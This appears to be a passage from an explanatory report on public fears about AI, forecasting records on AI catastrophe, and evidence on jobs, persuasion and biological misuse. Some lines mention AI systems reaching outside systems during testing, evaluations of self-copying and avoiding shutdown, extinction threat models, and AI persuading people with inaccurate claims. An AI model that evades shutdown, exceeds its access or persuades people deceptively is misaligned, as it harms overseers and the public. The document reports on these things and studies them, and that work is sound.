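| Dating | 1.22 | 0.13 | 10% |

Fear was the most important of the four factors studied for language, but even there it accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. In medicine, its share was too small to distinguish from zero, and people's lower excitement about the AI advance mattered most. In dating, the main factor was that people saw less benefit to humanity. A company that only calmed people's fears would therefore leave most of the mistrust in place.

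Only the passages were randomly assigned. Participants rated their fear and trust together, so some may have felt afraid because they distrusted what they had read. The passages also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. Replika is a product that someone might become attached to, whereas the passage on love described a scientific finding that the reader didn't have to act on. The two medical passages, both about tools against cancer, were the best matched and produced the smallest gap. Some of the mistrust in the other fields may therefore come from the choice of passages.

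The gap in medicine also differed between men and women. Men trusted the AI cancer test almost as much as the experimental treatment, with a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, while the gap among women was about 0.35. Nobody checked whether the men's or the women's level of trust was better justified.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about AI causing extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and fake intimate images. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800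 Americans.

Each participant read either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. The researchers realised that this question mixed different judgements, so they later asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

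The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
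| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, whereas they would be consistently negative if the headlines had distracted people. That figure, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found no such fall. In the first experiment, reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

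This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individual readers forget about present harms, but weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. A reader can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a ministry that spends more on one may have to spend less on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes a similar distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

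Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI with 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the team work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have reason to look for messages that move people. But as with fear appeals about health, a message can move people without being accurate, and the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't measure accuracy either.

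### Warnings, lessons and practice

In experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes, videos in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they didn't, and then showed them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos, but no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

Using AI can make people more worried about it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and introduced a randomly chosen half to ChatGPT. That half worked faster and wrote better, and for a while they became both more excited and more concerned about AI. Unlike the polls, this experiment isolated the effect of using AI, at least for a first encounter with a 2023 chatbot. The added concern may well have been reasonable, since the participants had just watched software do part of their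 job, but the experiment did not test that.

Teaching people about AI has had mixed effects on how well they use it. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) gave some people a short tutorial on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. After the tutorial, participants who were good at the task relied less on the model in unfamiliar cases, where it was less reliable, but those who were bad at the task changed little. The experiment measured whether people relied on the model at the right times, which is more useful to know than whether they felt better about using it.

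### Why less fear is not always an improvement

Suppose a chatbot gives an office worker 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong. She is nervous about AI but can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so she checks 50 at random. The table shows what would happen on average if she then watched a reassuring video or took a course that taught her to recognise doubtful answers.

| | Answers she checks | Wrong answers she catches | Wrong answers she misses |
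|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| After the reassuring video | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| After the course | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Both the video and the course make her less nervous, and she checks 30 fewer answers after either one. But after the video, she misses more errors than before. A researcher who measured only her anxiety, or how often she used the chatbot without checking, would still call both a success.

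Researchers could test whether a course on AI improves people's judgement by randomly assigning some people to the course, some to an equally long course on another subject, and some to a soothing video with no useful information. Everyone would rate their fear of particular harms before and after, and give probabilities for many questions with checkable answers. Some answers would already be known, such as whether a recorded voice is cloned or a chatbot's answer is wrong. Others would become known within a year, such as whether reported losses to voice-cloning fraud had risen, or whether a developer had disclosed another case of a model reaching an outside system during testing.

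The questions would have to include dangers that people tend to underestimate as well as ones they exaggerate. Otherwise, anything that made people calmer about every danger would look like an improvement. The researchers would also need to ask separately what people would do, because, as with Nesse's smoke detectors, a precaution can make sense even when the danger is unlikely.

The course would have worked if it lowered people's Brier scores more than the alternatives did, and if their fear rose for the likelier and more serious harms and fell for the others. Average fear might go up even if the course worked. The researchers should test everyone again some months later, because the extra concern among Noy and Zhang's participants faded with time.

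The same design could test how people respond to incident reports. Some participants could read the transcript of the TaskRabbit test while others read a popular retelling. All could then predict what newer models would do in similar tests. But learning to judge fraud or test results well may not make people better at judging the chance of human extinction.

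## Forecasting records and the warnings of experts

Researchers can now check some of the predictions made by people who worry a lot about AI and by people who hardly worry. If the worried people had been more accurate so far, that would be a reason to take their longer-range fears more seriously. The best evidence comes from tournaments and surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation.

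### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Most earned the title in an earlier tournament on world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate for several years.

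Participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for them. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and earned more for accurate predictions.

Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for human extinction caused by AI, defined as a population below 5,000.

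| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons and might need to succeed only once.

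Neither side changed the other's mind much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried the others were. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024, and misjudging other people's opinions doesn't show that someone is wrong about AI.

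The format may also have discouraged participants from trying to persuade each other. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and struggling with hastily written notes. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

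The AI experts' median came from only about 30 people, who were not a random sample of their field. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people treat AI risk as a priority. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, much as Americans who worry about AI also worry more about speeding.

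Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, and many of them had discussed forecasting together for years.

The groups disagreed less about how to spend money. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one. The superforecasters may have thought that AI risk received too little money, or that the next dollar would do more good against AI risk.

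### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

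Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability they assigned to what actually happened on four questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
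| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly, which would explain both results.

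Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then did not happen. This comparison is therefore a poor test for people who mainly worry that an unlikely event might one day occur.

The institute then compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of risk for the rest of the century and found that the correlations were all close to zero. On this evidence, people who worry more about AI have predicted the near future about as accurately as people who worry less. The AI questions among the 38 were about progress, not harm, so they hardly test whether the worry is justified.

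### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine superforecasters and two experts formed the sceptical group, and 11 experts formed the concerned group. The concerned participants were recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

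Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

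Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was less convinced, because the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

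Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a good crux might change someone's mind. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of the two later estimates is 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25), as Carlsmith's rule requires. So even a question she considers very informative will probably move her estimate by less than five points.

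Most of the gap came from the groups' long-term expectations. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the groups were asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, their estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

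The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, and neither group could show which one fits AI.

The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. This distrust has some basis, because five independent steps that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. But the concerned group could apply the same arithmetic to survival if survival also depends on many things going right. Counting steps therefore favours whichever outcome is assumed to be the default.

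People can disagree widely about the probability of a disaster and still agree that it is too high. Some sceptics were themselves worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### Larger surveys of experts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the forecasts from May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, but this time the experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

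| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow case, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% from 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because different people answered and the 2022 question didn't specify how fast AI would progress.

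The experts and superforecasters were more pessimistic than the public about smaller disasters. The experts estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters estimated 70%, and the public 35%.

In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences about the future of the field. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Only about 15% of the people they contacted replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

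The answers also depended on the wording. Another group of researchers estimated the chance of such a disaster happening because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. At least one of those medians is therefore a poor guide to what the field believes.

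Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In the tournament results, their estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. A member of its staff said the team had been surprised, but thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. Nobody had tested this, so a single percentage for extinction deserves little trust, even from an expert.

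### Underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating danger

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since the tournament. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The result warrants caution because, according to a note on the same page, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

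In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had finished.

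An estimate of the danger from AI combines how likely powerful AI is with how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it exists, so people who underestimated progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought it was 88% likely. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe therefore implies a risk of about 0.13% if powerful AI is developed (0.12 ÷ 0.9), so becoming certain that it was coming would barely raise their estimate. This calculation treats the group's medians as one person's opinions, but it shows that the two groups disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do.

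Timing still matters, because a society with less time to prepare may handle AI worse. The panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI could replace human labour by 2070. The same group's median estimate of extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%. By their own reasoning, evidence of faster progress should make superforecasters somewhat more worried, but it would not bring their estimates near 20%.

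### Why calibration on rare events is hard to check

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The event happens with probability p, for a Brier penalty of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the first part of the penalty, p(1 − p), because she can't know which events will happen. The second part, (p − q)², is the extra penalty for giving the wrong probability. If the true rate is 5%, a forecaster who says 1% gets an extra penalty of 0.04², or 0.0016. That is tiny compared with the 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95) that chance adds to her penalty and to that of a forecaster who correctly says 5%.

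Suppose one forecaster says 5% on every question, another says 1%, and a fraction f of the events happen. Their average penalties are f − 0.10f + 0.0025 and f − 0.02f + 0.0001. The first is lower when 0.08f is greater than 0.0024, so the forecaster who says 5% does better whenever more than 3% of the events happen.

If the true rate is 5%, the observed fraction will usually be near 5%, but it varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation over n independent questions, is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n). To tell the forecasters apart by two standard errors, the two-point distance between 5% and 3% has to equal two standard errors, so each must be one percentage point:

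0.0475 ÷ n = 0.01², so n = 475.

With only 38 such questions, the forecaster who says 1% would win if at most one of the events happened. The chance of that is about 43%, even though his forecasts are one-fifth of the true probability.

It takes fewer questions to show that a forecaster is too worried than to show that one is too calm. If the true rate were 1%, the same method would need only 99 questions to show that the forecaster who says 5% is wrong, because results vary less when events are rarer.

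Real forecasting questions are seldom independent, which makes the problem worse. AI scores on mathematics and on long texts rose together, partly for the same reasons, so four questions about them provide less evidence than four unrelated ones. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against even one useful result. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because results come slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

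### Warnings from the people who build AI

Few people who fear advanced AI have tested a model for dangerous abilities themselves. They rely mostly on what researchers, companies and journalists tell them. This is reasonable, since people believe in viruses and distant galaxies on the same basis, but it means they have to judge how reliable those sources are.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't. But their companies also sell AI systems, and critics say that alarm makes these products sound powerful.

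Defenders of the companies often argue that warnings invite regulation, which firms normally try to avoid. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2023 that some large companies would welcome regulation, because strict licensing would burden smaller competitors and people who share their models freely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked American senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law, and in 2024 the company opposed a safety bill in California. This behaviour is consistent with cynicism, but also with a sincere fear of AI and a belief that those particular laws were badly designed.

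AI companies also have a commercial interest in reassuring people, which critics of their warnings mention less often. A bank won't buy an AI agent that it expects to delete its records, and investors may avoid a firm that faces large lawsuits. The petrol industry had similar reasons to fund research on leaded fuel. An AI company can warn about future systems while reassuring customers about the one it sells now. Anyone who discounts a company's warnings because of its commercial interests should discount its reassurances too.

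A discounted warning can still count as evidence. Its weight depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 2%, and thinks a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 3%. Now suppose an employee would have to give up a fortune to warn people, and would do so 20% of the time if the danger were real but only 2% of the time if it were not. That warning multiplies the odds by ten and raises the chance from 2% to about 17%. These invented numbers illustrate why a warning that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than one that may help him.

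Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Such agreements make the silence of other former employees hard to interpret, because some may have kept quiet to protect their money.

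Ten warnings are weaker evidence than ten independent ones if the people giving them have read the same essays and work in the same few offices. Respected scientists also disagree, so trusting the most eminent expert doesn't settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, while LeCun, who then worked at Meta, called such fears preposterous.

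### Whether people can learn to forecast better

Training improves forecasts of ordinary events. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics in which researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, combine several estimates, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had Brier scores about 6 to 11% better than untrained ones. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain but a large one for so little training.

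Combining forecasts also improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A person who is unsure how much to fear an AI harm could ask several well-informed people to estimate its probability before discussing it with each other, then take the middle estimate.

These methods should work best for harms that have already been recorded. Someone afraid of voice-cloning fraud can start from the number of her bank's customers who lost money to it in the past year and adjust that number as the software improves. The methods help much less with extinction. The training teaches people to look for similar past events, but the sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks together without agreeing on which events were similar.

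## What the record of AI harms shows

Forecasters disagree most about AI harms that have never happened. There is now some evidence on lost work, political manipulation, biological misuse and loss of control, though its quality varies a lot. Economists have payroll data on millions of workers, while the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in producing a virus had 153 participants.

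### Jobs for young workers

The strongest sign that AI is reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers on those payrolls each month until June 2026. They split occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest.

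The 19% is a gap between two sets of jobs, not the share of young workers AI has put out of work. Exposed jobs accounted for about 57% of the age group's employment, so their decline reduced that employment by about six percentage points, and growth in other jobs offset about four of them. Employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, so the harm falls on people who were not hired.

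Some details point to AI as a cause. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025 and has widened since. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Other details make the cause less certain. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and when the researchers allowed for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or AI may be best at the work graduates do, and the data can't separate these explanations. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's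 records, which over-represent large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can affect, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. High exposure to remote work and high exposure to AI each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires when the researchers analysed them separately. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work persisted, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They argue that juniors need supervision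 and learn from the people around them, and that both are harder at a distance, so firms prefer to hire people who already know the job. Federal Reserve researchers have reached a similar view, estimating that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP data, the difference fell only from about 18 points to 15. The teams may disagree partly because Lambert and Schindler studied hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted everyone employed up to June 2026, after AI had had longer to spread. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar harm to young workers in the United States and Britain. That agreement is weaker evidence if those researchers also ranked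 occupations by exposure to AI, because they could all be mistaking the effects of remote work for those of AI.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used an American household survey to check whether unemployment among recent graduates jumped in June, July and August 2026. It didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives the rate as 7.3%, which was higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

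The 19% gap and the missing spike can both be real. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a hospital doesn't appear among the exposed jobs in ADP's records, but she isn't unemployed. A gap that has widened steadily for years also needn't cause a jump in any one summer, and a household survey could miss a modest rise.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which entry-level staff grew by 12% over two years at the companies that invested most in AI. The study doesn't show that AI creates junior jobs, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI and more reason to recruit. The three economists NPR interviewed disagreed about how much AI is affecting jobs now, but all expected a major change.

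A 23-year-old who wants to work in customer service or software has decent grounds for worrying about getting a first job. The same data give much less support to a 50-year-old who expects to lose his job, or to anyone who thinks mass unemployment has already begun.

### Persuasion and elections

AI can now change people's political opinions better than some very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system or a human. The table compares the change in agreement with the change after a non-political chat.

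| Human persuaders | Points they added | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by one point, which was not statistically significant.

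The AI's main advantage was the volume of text it produced. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This advantage is less mysterious than the word "manipulation" suggests, but it is still troubling because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

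In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

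None of the experiments measured votes, and a 1.9-point shift in agreement with a policy is not the same as a 1.9-point shift in the vote. Even if it were, a campaign that held such a conversation with one voter in ten would gain only about 0.2 percentage points (0.1 × 1.9), enough to decide only a very close election. Conversations in the last week of a campaign might do more because their effects would have less time to fade. But the rival campaign could use the same technology, and voters who aren't paid to take part may not spend 14 minutes on a conversation. American campaigns have long struggled to persuade voters. When Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people chose in general elections was zero.

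According to sources that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters. This is evidence that they try to influence elections, but it doesn't show that they have changed a result. Catherine Connolly won Ireland's presidential election with about 63% of the vote despite the fake video of her withdrawing. To show that AI had changed a result, researchers would need to know who had encountered it and how those people would otherwise have voted, which they can rarely find out.

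AI might also affect politics without swinging an election. If persuasive AI becomes a normal part of campaigning, the companies that own the best models could decide which causes those models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiments did not test it.

### Help with biological weapons

Language models score well on written virology tests, and people worry that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave about half only the internet, and the rest the internet plus leading AI models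 with safety filters switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or having multiplied it by more than two and a half.

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a post hoc analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before failing. In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without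 it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed and 12% of those without. Both forecasts were too high, although forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on written tests. High scores had evidently led people to overestimate how much a model can help someone with no laboratory experience.

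The trial can't show that biological misuse is unlikely. Hong and colleagues left out some of the hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few participants who succeeded might have failed outside the trial. But the models date from mid-2025, and the participants were less able than experts to recognise a wrong answer or ask good questions. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

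Developers' assessments of newer models are less reassuring. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-resourced group is very different from an undergraduate working alone, and the models are about a year apart. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

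Even a small effect could matter when the harm is so large. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempted an attack and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every ten years. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that would become one about every seven years, or more often if AI also encouraged more people to try. Both starting numbers are hypothetical, and the trial doesn't provide real ones, but the size of the danger depends on them far more than on the difference between 1.4 and 1.

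### Agents that reached outside systems

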